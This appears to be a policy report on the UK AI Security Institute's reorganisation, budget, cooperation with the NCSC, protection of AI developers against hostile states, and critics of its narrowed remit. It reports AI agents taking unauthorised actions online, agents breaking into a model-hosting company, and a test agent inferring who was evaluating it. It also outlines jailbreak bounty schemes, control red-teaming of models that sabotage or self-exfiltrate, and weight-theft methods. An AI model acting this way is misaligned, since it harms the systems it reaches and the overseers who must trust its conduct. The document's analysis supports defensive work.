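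The Cabinet Office's fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*, explicitly places the AI Taskforce in the OPMC, but states only that AISI "will move to the Cabinet Office". Some accounts place AISI in the OPMC too, probably because that sentence appears under the OPMC heading. They could be right, since the fact sheet does not list every function that moved there, but it is safer to describe AISI as part of the Cabinet Office.

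AISI's website does not settle the matter, because at the end of November 2026 the page with a letter from AISI's two directors still described the institute as part of DSIT, which had ceased to exist four months earlier (de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*).

The move brought AISI closer to the Prime Minister. Narayan, previously a junior minister, became minister of state for AI and began attending cabinet meetings. The post was shared between the Cabinet Office and the new business department. The Technology Secretary had also attended cabinet, but represented a whole department.

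Some evidence suggests that Burnham listens to AISI. On 30 November he told a committee of MPs that AISI believed, without being certain, that AI might advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, according to an Associated Press report carried by WSOC-TV (2026). The same day, Downing Street published the directors' letter to him, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). But AISI had a direct route to the Prime Minister through Leung before the move, so the move does not explain all of its influence.

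It is less clear whether the move brought AISI closer to the intelligence agencies. The Cabinet Office has long housed officials who coordinate national security policy for the Prime Minister, and some of them are now colleagues of AISI's staff. That could lead to more cooperation, but nothing published shows that it has. The fact sheet did not put any agency in charge of AISI.

The move may have made some joint work more awkward. DSIT had contained both AISI and the officials who helped the NCSC defend government computers. By October the cyber minister was in the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS), so a project involving all three groups needed two departments and an agency. Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, also warned that random reorganisations drive civil servants to leave. There seems to be no public data on whether AISI lost staff.

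### Budget and headcount

By June 2026 AISI had about 200 staff. More than 100 were technical, up from 23 in February 2024, and the rest worked on policy, operations, delivery and national security.

AISI's main funding has come through DSIT, a civilian department. In the Spending Review of June 2025, four months after ministers renamed AISI for its work on security, the government still funded it as part of the AI Opportunities Action Plan, a programme for economic growth through AI. It allocated AISI £240 million of the £2 billion that DSIT received for the plan (Civil Service World's *Spending Review*), enough for a little over three and a half years at AISI's stated budget of £66 million a year. LASR, by contrast, started with money from a national security fund.

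On 24 October 2026, four days before the Budget, the government promised AISI another £120 million. Neither The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* (2026) nor other coverage says how many years the money covers. If it came on top of the existing £66 million, AISI's annual budget would nearly triple if the money were all spent in one year, or rise by about 60% if it were spread over three.

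AISI also has priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion, which lets it run experiments it could not otherwise afford. The £1.5 billion is not part of AISI's budget, and other researchers also use the facilities.

*UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026) described AISI as the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates the most advanced models. Its American counterpart receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press. That comparison seems to count only £66 million for AISI, worth about $88 million in October, and to leave out the extra £120 million. It also covers only the two institutes. GCHQ and the American intelligence agencies keep their spending on AI testing secret, so the comparison does not show which country spends more altogether.

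### Joint research and guidance

According to Powell's *Securing the age of AI*, the NCSC's technical director for AI security research, publicly identified only as Kate S, said that AISI is largely responsible for testing the safety of AI. The NCSC joins in where AISI's work overlaps with its own expertise, particularly on models that are good at hacking and on the strength of safeguards. The two bodies' published joint work fits this description.

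The clearest example is the AI Security Institute's article *From bugs to bypasses*, of 2 September 2025, by Kate S and Robert Kirk, a research scientist at AISI. It examines whether methods for dealing with flaws in ordinary software would also work for jailbreaks. Software companies often invite outsiders to report flaws privately, and may pay a reward, so that the companies can fix the flaws before criminals find them. OpenAI and Anthropic had recently started similar schemes for people who found ways round their models' safeguards.

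For the article, AISI drew on its experience testing the safeguards of frontier models and helping judge a public competition to attack AI agents, while the NCSC drew on its own research and its existing guidance on handling reports of software flaws (Professional Security). They thought the schemes could help keep safeguards effective after a model's release, but warned that sorting through the reports could take a lot of work and that a company needed good basic security first. They said a company should also state clearly what counts as a successful attack, look for weaknesses itself before inviting outsiders, and make each report easy to reproduce.

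They left some difficult questions open, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. One was how to judge the severity of a jailbreak without knowing where people will use the model. A trick that makes a chatbot swear might matter much more if it also works on an agent with access to a company's payments. Another was what to do when the same attack works on several companies' models, since the company that receives the report cannot fix all of them.

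AISI and the NCSC wrote about defence again in spring 2026, just after AISI published results showing that AI agents were getting better at realistic attacks. According to AISI's summary, *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, the joint article considered how defenders could use the same abilities to strengthen systems, detect and investigate intruders, and respond automatically. The NCSC published the full text. AISI's summary does not show who contributed what.

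### Searching government code for flaws

The results of a more practical project appeared in June 2026. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre, a partnership between the NCSC and DSIT, had held weekly sessions in which staff from nine government organisations used frontier models to look for weaknesses in code the government had already published. Specialists from AISI and the NCSC worked with them. The Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* explains that the organisers gave the teams access to the models and let them build their own tools.

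One team arranged six AI agents in a chain, each checking the previous one's conclusions. In one case an agent lowered its rating of a weakness after finding a backup mechanism. A team member then checked the results by hand. Another team used ordinary scanning software to list possible weaknesses, then had a model investigate whether an attacker could combine them.

In a month the teams made 407 findings and spent £13,000 on using the models, or about £32 per finding, not counting anyone's time. The most serious included a flaw in code supporting an important digital service. An outsider could have made the project's automated system run their own code by posting a specially written comment on a proposed change, and might then have stolen passwords or altered the project. The organisers found no evidence that anyone had exploited the weaknesses, and the departments fixed all the critical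 ones.

The figure of 407 slightly overstates the results, because some of the weaknesses were already known and other protections limited the danger they posed. Still, the project produced evidence about real government systems, which AISI's simulated networks cannot provide. It also supported AISI's earlier finding that many of the best models are about equally good at scanning code if people design the task well.

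This is good evidence of cooperation, although the published account leaves out which specialists did what. The departments' own teams seem to have done most of the work. AISI later ran a similar two-week exercise on the cloud system it uses for research (AI Security Institute, *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*).

### The NCSC's statement of August 2026

The NCSC issued a separate statement in August after a series of tests in which AI agents took unauthorised actions on the open internet. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called for strong safeguards, real-time supervision and clear plans for the unexpected. He said that detecting an incident afterwards would not be enough.

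Whitehouse did not mention AISI, whose own agents had taken unauthorised actions in July. His advice applied equally to AISI and the companies, and AISI said it would monitor tests as they ran. The NCSC may have helped AISI plan the new controls, but neither body has published evidence of this. The NCSC had a view on how to run such tests, but the statement is not evidence that it supervised AISI's.

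### The October 2026 cyber measures

On 12 October the government announced more joint work. According to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), it would expand two trials that had helped find and fix more than 1,000 "potential cyber vulnerabilities" in government systems. The sessions whose results appeared in June were part of this work. The summary at the top of the press release omits the word "potential", which makes the results sound more certain.

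Narayan also said in his speech that the time to fix known weaknesses had fallen from 50 days to eight. He credited a central monitoring service and did not attribute this to AISI or frontier models. He, security minister Dan Jarvis and the cyber minister would lead the wider use of frontier AI to find weaknesses in government systems (Infosecurity Magazine).

The government would also consider amending the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to protect hospitals, utilities and other essential services against AI systems that escape human control. Possible measures included reporting serious incidents and near misses. Infosecurity Magazine described the amendments as settled, but the Cabinet Office had promised only to explore them.

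On 24 October the government also set aside £60 million for a National Cyber Shield, which would use AI agents to defend against attacks, and £70 million for a centre that would look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure and the wider economy, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*. The Shield resembles a plan that the NCSC and DSIT had published in July for using frontier AI to defend the whole country (FutureScot). Biological security received £165 million, including £100 million for a new laboratory. AISI's £120 million was less than a third of the £415 million total. Ministers were giving much of the work of defending the country to other bodies, and the coverage did not mention a role for AISI in either cyber project.

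AISI would work with the NCSC and DCMS to prepare to respond to and contain incidents caused by AI agents, because these could spread faster and further than the emergencies governments usually plan for. An agent might, for example, copy stolen passwords to several networks while officials were still working out whose system it had come from. The NCSC already helps organisations manage cyber attacks, and AISI has studied how agents behave and how people might control them, so the likely division of work is fairly clear. But the October announcement did not specify that division or who would take charge during an incident.

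## What protection AI developers get against hostile states

AI developers in Britain can get warnings, advice and emergency help from the state against foreign intelligence services, but they have to build and pay for their own defences. Most of the help comes from the NCSC and MI5. AISI's clearest contribution is its part in a research programme on secure computing for AI, which does not appear to have published any results. British law punishes people who steal for a foreign power, but it does not specifically require an AI company to protect its weights or to tell the government if they are stolen.

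### How a state could attack a developer

The most obvious target is a model's weights. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the American research organisation RAND (2024), gives reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Using a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. Someone who steals the weights therefore avoids nearly all the expense and escapes the developer's monitoring. The research agenda *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes the risk that a thief could then pass on an unrestricted copy. By 2024 at least one leading model, and arguably two, had leaked and could not be recovered. RAND's examples were models from Meta and Mistral, and neither leak was a known theft by a state.

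A foreign intelligence service may not need to hack an AI developer if it can recruit someone inside. RAND's list of attack methods includes bribing or blackmailing an employee and getting the service's own candidate hired. The specialists RAND interviewed disagreed about many kinds of attack but generally agreed that insiders were a significant risk.

A state might also prefer to sabotage a rival's model rather than steal it. It could plant poisoned documents in the training data, as LASR's researchers and others have studied, or have an insider alter the training code so that the model writes software with hidden weaknesses. RAND left poisoning out because it was concerned only with theft. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) covers the integrity and availability of a developer's critical assets as well as their secrecy, on the grounds that states have strong incentives to acquire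 advanced AI or to stop rivals from having it.

The last method is to query the model through accounts that can look like those of ordinary customers, so the attacker doesn't need to break in. In distillation, someone puts a very large number of questions to a model and trains another model on the answers. In extraction, the attacker uses the answers to work out the original model's weights. The copy is usually worse than the original. RAND's experts were very unsure how well such attacks worked or would work in future.

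Besides model weights, a developer's secrets include the techniques and know-how that make models better. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) identifies 44 ways to steal this knowledge. It is much harder to contain than weights, which are a huge file that a company can lock away, because it is spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads, and an engineer can give away a training method in a short conversation.

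### What it takes to keep a state out

RAND's 2024 report sorted attackers into five groups by skill and resources, and described a security level (SL) for resisting each group. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Weights only on servers, outside security reviews |
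| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Software that lets staff use weights without copying them; two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading states | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; vetting of investors; four layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, except in production use; eight layers |

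The limit on how fast data can leave works because the weights are so large. Suppose they take up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, and the hardware lets out no more than one million bits a second. A thief would need 8 million seconds, about 93 days, to get the whole file out, which would give the security team three months to notice. But a company with millions of customers has to send out far more than a million bits a second just to answer their questions. Some of RAND's experts thought the measure extremely useful and easy to work with, while others thought it would fail to stop thieves and seriously hinder legitimate work.

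The experts disagreed even more about SL4 and SL5 in general. A few believed the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others believed no system could seriously hinder the best state attackers. RAND based its levels on interviews with about thirty experts, and nobody had tested a complete SL5 system against a real intelligence service, so the levels are best read as informed judgements about how much effort it takes to defend against each kind of attacker.

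RAND concluded that reaching the top security level, SL5, "is currently not possible." Some of the necessary equipment did not exist, and a company would probably need help from the national security community to put all the measures in place. This matters for Britain because a developer cannot simply buy protection against the most capable states.

Later work has added detail without changing that conclusion much. The *SL5 Standard* assumes an attack comparable to 1,000 people working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion, using methods years ahead of anything public. Sella Nevo, lead author of RAND's 2024 report, has since proposed a US national effort to reach SL5. In July 2026, *AI Security Priorities* still counted protecting weights from top-tier attackers among the hardest problems in AI security.

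The leading AI developers do not state their security levels, so outsiders can only estimate them, as the speaker did in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI. The speaker also said that some weights were still on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though this was becoming less common. Keeping weights off local devices is one of RAND's requirements for SL2.

The attackers have also changed since 2024. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo expects AI models to increasingly strengthen adversaries that have fewer resources. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and reached its production database, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. No government was behind that attack, which makes it harder to assume that only a large state can mount a serious operation against an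 AI company.

### Who does what in Britain

No British body is in charge of protecting AI developers. The table divides the work into seven tasks. "None" in the last column means that no role for AISI is on public record.

| Task | Who does it | Power | AISI's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning of threats | NCSC, MI5 | Can advise but not compel | Measures what models could do for attackers |
| Security advice | NCSC, NPSA, ministers | Voluntary codes and guidance | Joint research; advice on good practice |
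| Staff vetting | The company | Employment contracts | None |
| Testing a company's defences | Testers the company hires | Contract | Tests safeguards and monitors, by agreement |
| Incident response | NCSC, police | NCSC by consent; police under criminal law | Planning for incidents caused by AI agents |
| Investment screening | Ministers | National Security and Investment Act 2021 | None |
| Prosecution | Police, prosecutors | National Security Act 2023 | None |

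#### Warnings and advice

The NCSC warns companies in public. In April 2026, for example, it and its foreign partners published advice on hidden networks that they believed most China-linked attackers were using, and in July it exposed a phishing campaign by a Russian state-supported group. The NCSC's free Early Warning service also alerts subscribers to signs of malicious activity on their networks. MI5 can warn a particular company privately. The Security Service Act 1989 makes MI5 responsible for protecting the country against espionage and sabotage, but gives it no power to order a company to improve its security.

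The NCSC has no such power either. Its slides for industry, *Cyber Security of AI Code of Practice and Technical Standard*, describe it as part of the government "but not a policy department or a regulator". The government's main advice on AI, the *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), is therefore voluntary. It came out two weeks before Kyle renamed AISI and builds on guidelines that the NCSC published in November 2023 with the support of 19 international partners.

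The code has 13 principles, and its advice covers most of the attacks described above. Under the code, developers should limit how fast customers can query a model, which slows attempts to copy it through its outputs. They should record where public training data came from, because poisoned data will probably be found only after training, if at all. They should also give staff only the access they need, and write and test a plan for incidents.

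The code gives little detail on protecting weights from theft. Developers "shall put proportionate protections in place" where weights could be confidential. "Shall" marks a requirement, but only for companies that choose to follow the code, and each decides what is proportionate. A firm that encrypts its files and one that builds an isolated data centre could both claim to comply, although RAND would put them several security levels apart. The vagueness is partly deliberate, because the code is meant for every organisation that builds or adapts an AI system, and most of them are not targets for a billion-dollar operation.

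The NPSA's *Secure Innovation* guidance, produced with the NCSC, covers some of the risks that the code mostly leaves out, such as a suspicious partner or a new employee with too much access. The guidance is for founders of technology companies and, like the code, is advisory.

Ministers have tried to persuade businesses in general to improve their security. In the April 2026 *Security Minister's speech to CYBERUK 2026*, Jarvis (2026) said that hostile states were trying to "quietly hollow us out" and called the cyber security of British business a matter of national security. The government invited companies to sign a Cyber Resilience Pledge, and the cyber minister wrote to the heads of more than 180 leading firms about it. According to the Cabinet Office's *Call to action for AI companies to work with UK Government*, signatories must make security a board responsibility, join Early Warning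 and require a basic security certificate from their suppliers. These steps would help a developer against ordinary criminals, but they are closer to RAND's first two levels than to its last two.

AISI has begun to give developers more general advice. On 12 October 2026 it set out the technical practices it thought frontier AI companies most urgently needed, and how it would work with industry to develop them. This work could become a way to raise security standards too, although AISI has no more power than the NCSC to insist on them.

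#### Vetting and testing

AI developers vet their own staff. Government security clearance is for people who need access to government secrets or sensitive sites, and a department or an approved contractor has to sponsor them, so a private company cannot get its engineers cleared just because they work on valuable models. It can confirm identities, ask previous employers for references and watch for unusual behaviour, within the limits of employment and privacy law. An engineer whose only link to a foreign intelligence service is a secret payment would probably pass these checks.

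Personnel security is a large gap in AI developers' protection against hostile states. RAND's SL4 includes an advanced insider threat programme and occasional tests of employees' integrity, and SL5 adds personal protection for executives and people who handle sensitive material. British agencies know a great deal about running such programmes for their own staff, but they don't have to run them for AI companies, and the companies don't have to ask.

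The company also arranges tests of its own defences. The government's code recommends independent security testers but does not require them to know how foreign intelligence services work. RAND considered this expertise essential from SL4 upwards.

AISI is an experienced tester, but its work on safeguards with Anthropic and OpenAI does not stop an engineer from copying a file. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* (September 2025) describes the purpose of that work as evaluating and strengthening safeguards, and reports that the companies gave AISI deep access to their systems.

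AISI's control red team comes closer by testing companies' internal monitors. The *SL5 Standard* treats an AI model that sabotages research or copies itself out of the company as a kind of insider, and notes that defences against it overlap substantially with defences against states. A monitor that spots an AI agent moving weights to an unusual place might also spot a spy who has taken control of that agent. Although the tests are meant to catch disloyal models rather than people, they are probably the most useful work AISI does inside AI companies.

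#### Response to an incident

If a company finds an intruder, it can ask the NCSC for help. The NCSC dealt with over 200 nationally significant incidents in the year before Jarvis's speech, more than double the previous year's number. The theft of a frontier model would presumably qualify as nationally significant, but the NCSC can respond only if it learns of the theft.

Companies have reason to keep quiet about stolen model weights, because news of a theft might frighten customers and investors and would show other attackers that the defences were weak. British data protection law requires a company to report many breaches of personal data within 72 hours, but weights are not normally personal data. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models sold in the EU to protect them adequately and to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office.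 A London company could therefore have a duty to report a theft to the AI Office but no equivalent duty to tell the NCSC.

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was in the House of Lords in October 2026, may narrow this gap. As introduced in November 2025, it would extend existing security and reporting duties to large data centres, so the owner of the data centre holding a model's weights might have to report an attack even if the developer did not have to. Ministers are also considering a system for reporting AI incidents, but it may not help much. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, told ITPro that the plans contained "no obligation on AI developers". She thought the reporting might apply only to victims, such as hospitals and power companies.

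Her criticism concerned harm that AI systems cause to others, but it applies at least as well to theft. A developer whose weights were stolen would be the victim, and the new rules might not cover it unless ministers count it as an essential service. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* also noted that much would depend on which organisations the rules covered and what counted as "frontier".

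#### Investment and prosecution

A foreign state could try to buy a stake in an AI developer to gain a seat on the board and learn the company's plans. The government has powers to intervene. Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, a buyer must notify the government before taking more than 25% of a company that does certain kinds of work in any of 17 sensitive areas, including AI. Ministers can block the deal, attach conditions or unwind it afterwards. They can also examine smaller purchases that would give the buyer material influence over the company, and purchases of assets such as intellectual property.

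The law gives less protection against small stakes. A fund that buys 10% usually does not have to notify anyone, so officials would have to notice the deal themselves. RAND's SL4 calls for vetting investors in general, which leaves the company to investigate the smaller ones. AISI could help ministers judge how sensitive a developer's technology is, but there is no public record of it doing so.

The National Security Act 2023 covers theft more directly than older secrecy laws, which dealt mainly with official information. It created an offence of obtaining or disclosing a trade secret for a foreign power, with a maximum sentence of 14 years. Model weights that a company keeps secret would very likely count as a trade secret, because publication would destroy their commercial value. The Act also covers helping a foreign intelligence service and sabotage, and the maximum sentence for sabotage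 is life imprisonment. Prosecutors in England and Wales need the Attorney General's consent to bring a case.

A long prison sentence may deter an engineer in London, but it is much less of a threat to the intelligence officer abroad who recruited him. It also cannot delete the stolen copy.

### An attempt on a London developer

Suppose a London company has trained a model that is exceptionally good at finding flaws in software. It rents space in a commercial data centre and employs 300 people, 40 of whom can work directly with the weights.

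A foreign intelligence service could target one of those 40, an engineer, by having someone pose as a recruiter online. The recruiter pays him well for a harmless report on the AI industry, then asks for more sensitive details. MI5 could step in if it already knew about the false recruiter. Otherwise, stopping the approach depends on the engineer becoming suspicious and telling his employer, and on the employer calling MI5 or the police. The company may require him to report such approaches, and the NPSA publishes advice on recognising them, but the company has no legal duty to train him to do either.

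The engineer is not allowed to copy the weights, so the service gives him a charging cable that contains a hidden transmitter. He plugs it into a colleague's computer, which gives the service a way into the network. RAND found that a $180 cable could give an attacker full remote control of a device. The company alone is responsible for stopping this. At SL3, it would minimise the number of people with access to the weights and let them use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult. At SL2, it might have neither protection. Under the government's code, the company could use whatever protections it considered proportionate.

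The service then starts moving the file out in small pieces, disguised as normal traffic. The company's own monitoring has the best chance of catching this. Early Warning might also alert the company if it has signed up and the data is going to an address the NCSC already knows is hostile. GCHQ might learn of the operation by spying on the foreign service, but the company cannot count on that.

Five weeks later an analyst at the company notices the traffic, and her managers have to decide whether to tell the state. If they call the NCSC, its specialists can help them find and remove the intruder while MI5 and the police look for the insider. British law probably also lets the managers deal with the intrusion privately. Even the engineer's arrest would depend on the company coming forward or MI5 finding out another way.

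If the transfer has finished, AISI is the obvious body to ask what the foreign service can do with the model. If AISI tested the model before release, it already knows roughly how good the model is at hacking with its safeguards removed, and could tell the NCSC which systems to protect first. But companies do not have to let AISI test their models, and the NCSC does not have to consult AISI, though it probably would because the two work closely together.

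AISI could therefore matter a great deal in the last stage but very little in the earlier ones, when the loss is still preventable.

### AISI's direct help: secure infrastructure

In January 2026 the UK government announced a project that does address theft. *Secure AI infrastructure* (2026) describes a joint research programme by AISI, the NCSC and the science department DSIT on methods to "protect model weights and other sensitive assets". The three bodies asked AI developers, cloud companies, chip makers and academics for their views by the end of February. The programme went beyond AISI's May 2025 agenda, which planned no work on building computers that would keep weights safe.

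The programme had eight possible research areas, and several match what RAND thought was missing. One would adapt equipment governments use to pass information between secret and ordinary networks, so that a model could answer questions while its weights stayed on the isolated network. Another would let a company prove that its machines were running exactly the weights and software it had approved, which would help detect sabotage as well as theft. A third would look for signs of theft in the very fast connections between chips in an AI data centre, where ordinary monitoring tools may detect little.

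The government was also interested in confidential computing, which uses hardware to protect data even while a program is using it. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was an important next step, although in 2024 it was not ready for routine use with large models. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, told the government that standard cloud security keeps out strangers but often leaves a model's weights visible to the cloud company's own software and senior administrators. A foreign intelligence service that recruited one of those administrators would not need anyone at the developer. The group has an interest in promoting the technology, but RAND had reached a similar view independently.

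The call was an early step that offered no contracts or grants. The government promised only to use the replies to set its research priorities and plan some technical pilots. Nobody seems to have announced a result or a pilot by early December 2026, though the work may well have continued after DSIT's abolition. Even if it all succeeds, the work will deal mainly with computers, so it would hinder a bribed engineer without helping anyone discover the bribe.

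AISI's leaders have known about the wider problem for years. In its 2024 report, RAND thanked Jade Leung and Geoffrey Irving, then AISI's chief technology officer and chief scientist, for their contributions. The institute's small role in developer security therefore probably reflects a division of labour rather than ignorance: the NCSC and the NPSA already existed to give this kind of advice and had decades of experience, whereas nobody else in government could test frontier models.

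### AISI's indirect help

The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* presents stronger safeguards as what developers gain from AISI's tests. These safeguards help against a hostile state only when it uses a model through an ordinary account, for instance to plan a cyber attack, because it then has to get past them like any other user. If the state steals the model, the safeguards may last only until it retrains the model.

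AISI's measurements of hacking ability are more useful to the people who guard the weights, because they suggest how quickly less capable attackers are gaining skills that only states used to have. A company that chose SL3 in 2024 because it feared criminals more than governments might decide from the 2026 results that criminals with a good model now call for SL4. The measurements also show which models would be most dangerous if stolen, and so which ones to spend money on protecting first. They are only a rough guide to defence, because AISI's simulated networks had no defenders.

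A foreign intelligence service can also use the published scores to decide which model is worth stealing. The added risk is probably small, since companies already advertise their models' abilities. Defenders would also lose more than spies would if AISI stopped publishing.

A more practical worry is that every outside tester gives an attacker another way in. AISI holds secrets from several competing companies, so part of their security depends on AISI's own. In April 2026 AISI reported that, despite its precautions, an AI agent in a closed test environment had worked out which organisation it was in, inferred a staff member's identity and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research. On 1 October, after the summer's incident, AISI published an update on the security of its testing systems and acknowledged that work remained. None of this suggests that a foreign service has got into AISI.

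### American developers and Google DeepMind

Even a much larger British programme would protect only part of the industry. Most frontier developers have their headquarters and much of their equipment in the United States, where the FBI and other American agencies are responsible for dealing with spies. AISI can tell Anthropic about a weakness in a model's safeguards, but British police cannot search for a foreign agent in San Francisco. AISI therefore has good reason to concentrate on testing, which it can do for a company anywhere.

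Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini models, has an American parent company, Alphabet, but its headquarters are in London. The Indian Express was therefore right only about ownership when it described Britain in October 2026 as "not home to any major AI developers". Many of the people a foreign intelligence service might want to recruit live and work in Britain, where MI5 operates and the National Security Act applies. Google's security staff protect the networks and may keep the model weights in another country. OpenAI and Anthropic also have offices in London. The British state could probably help all three companies most by protecting them from human spies, which is MI5's speciality and not something AISI has a public role in.

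MI5 may already be helping to protect AI developers from hostile states. If it had warned Google DeepMind about a suspicious job applicant, or if the NCSC had helped to redesign a developer's network, the agency would probably not announce it, and the company would have good reason to keep quiet too. The lack of public examples is therefore weak evidence about what the agencies do. It is somewhat better evidence about AISI, which publicises much of its work with companies, including research partnerships with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and ElevenLabs. AISI could still have a large secret programme to protect developers from spies, but it would have to leave one of its main activities out of its budget, job advertisements and research agenda.

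By December 2026, Parliament had not required AI developers to reach any particular level of security, have their defences tested or report the theft of a model. The agencies may help developers in private, but any legal duty would be publicly known because Parliament passes its laws in public. Companies can refuse whatever help the agencies offer.

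## What critics said the renaming cost

Most critics of the renaming spoke within days of it, in February 2025, before anyone outside government knew what AISI would do next. By late 2026 AISI had done nearly two years of work under its new name, and that record supports some of their objections better than others. A separate complaint, that AISI has no power over the companies whose models it tests, became more prominent during 2026.

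### Bias and discrimination

Michael Birtwistle, an associate director at the Ada Lovelace Institute, was among the first to object. He was "deeply concerned" that the government had explicitly cut bias from AISI's work, The Independent reported. Ministers had promised to tackle a range of social harms through the institute, and he could not tell whether they still had a plan to do so. In comments to Meyer, he also named privacy and pointed out that these harms were already well established.

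After scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, Birtwistle also warned that a failure to act on such risks could turn the public against AI. This challenged Kyle by his own reasoning, because he had argued in Munich that businesses would use AI only if they could trust it. Andrew Dudfield, head of AI at the fact-checking organisation Full Fact, called the change "another disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations". He worried that the government would leave decisions about training data to the most powerful internet platforms.

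Kyle replied that other programmes in his department dealt with bias, and that it was not the job of AISI's scientists to decide what counted as discrimination. His first point is a reasonable answer to some of the scandals. In the best-known Dutch case, the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, and its risk-scoring system treated foreign nationality as a warning sign. AISI tests frontier models, so it would never have examined that system. A regulator with the power to inspect the tax authority would have had a better chance of catching the problem.

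The reply is weaker for general-purpose models. A bank, a council and a recruitment agency may all build on the same model, and they may all lack the skill to test it properly. If testers find before release that the model marks down job applicants with foreign names, the developer can fix it once for everybody. AISI relies on the same reasoning when it tests whether models can help people with weapons.

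The second part of Kyle's reply is weaker. AISI could measure how differently a model treats two groups and leave ministers to decide whether the difference is unfair. It already measures how good models are at hacking without deciding whether companies may release them.

### AISI's later research on society

AISI did keep studying how AI affects society. The largest example, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin et al., 2025), measured how far 19 language models could change people's political opinions. Five of its ten authors worked at AISI, and the journal *Science* published it in December 2025.

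The researchers ran three experiments with a total of 76,977 UK adults. Participants rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100, talked to a model that had been told to argue for a particular side, and then rated their agreement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The researchers measured a model's effect as the difference between the two groups' average final ratings. For one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, the effect was nearly 12 points. The persuasive conversations lasted nine minutes on average. When the researchers surveyed participants in the first experiment again a month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

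A model's size and its knowledge of the user had fairly small effects on how persuasive it was, although many people had feared these would matter most. Using ten times as much computing power in training added about 1.6 points, and giving the model personal information about the user added less than half a point on average. The further training that developers do after this initial stage could matter more, since two versions of GPT-4o of the same size differed by 3.5 points. Telling a model to use plenty of facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than just telling it to be persuasive. However, the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

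The researchers also had a second model pick the most convincing of at least 12 replies at each turn. This raised the effect of a small open-weight model from about six points to nine, which at least matched an older version of GPT-4o. A foreign government or a political group could therefore run a persuasive chatbot without a large AI company's help. National security officials would obviously be interested in that result, but the study would have fitted the 2023 remit just as well.

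Changing someone's answer in a survey is easier than getting them to do something. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) describes experiments in which a frontier model tried to persuade people to sign one of eight real UK petitions. The researchers counted only people who completed every step of signing and still found a sizable effect.

AISI has also studied people who rely on chatbots emotionally. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 included a survey of about 2,000 people in Britain. A third had used AI for emotional purposes in the past year, and 4% did so every day. A survey like this cannot show whether chatbots make people dependent or whether people who are already lonely use them more.

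A randomised trial is better at separating the two. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes one with 20 daily sessions. The researchers altered the model's internal activity so that its replies either encouraged a closer relationship with the user or discouraged one, and they varied the strength, or dose, of the change. They also compared emotional conversations with political ones, and personalised replies with ordinary ones. The effects depended on both the dose and how long people had been using the model. A study of a single laboratory conversation could easily miss an effect that builds up over weeks.

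In June 2026 the AI Security Institute published RealityTest, a set of tests that checks whether an AI system admits to being an AI when people ask. It covers five languages, in both text and speech.

These studies examine how AI affects people's beliefs, feelings and relationships. None tests whether a model treats one group worse than another. Hackenburg and colleagues collected participants' age, gender and political views for part of the research, but used them to see whether personal details made a model more persuasive. Testing for discrimination needs a different design, such as sending a model the same job application under different names. AISI used such a design in its 2024 careers test and could have repeated it on each new model fairly cheaply, but it has published nothing showing that it did.

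Birtwistle was therefore right about bias, and apparently about privacy too. His wider fear, that AISI would neglect a range of harms to society, has only partly come true. The loss is hard to measure because AISI had published only two studies of bias before it stopped working on the subject, and nobody knows how much more it would have done.

### Support for the narrower focus

Public support for the narrower focus came almost entirely from the government and AISI itself. Hogarth, AISI's chair, told UKAuthority that the criminal misuse team and closer work with the national security community were "the next stage" in tackling serious risks to the public. Kyle thought the change made the institute's purpose clearer.

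A better argument for the shift than either of them gave is that AISI has a limited number of technical staff, and few other organisations can test whether a model would help someone make a nerve agent. Universities and charities can test for bias using the public version of a model and no secret information, so somebody else could probably do AISI's work on bias but not its work on chemical weapons. The main weakness of this argument is that outsiders usually get a model only after its release, when the bias may already have affected people.

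In November 2026, Cavanaugh and Camilleri similarly argued that AISI should concentrate on work where it adds something unique and avoid overstretching its technical staff. But they also wanted ministers to widen its 2025 remit so that it could help build up British companies that test and certify AI systems. They said the organisations that had grown up around AISI and the Bletchley summit already supported 12,500 jobs and added more than £1 billion a year to the economy.

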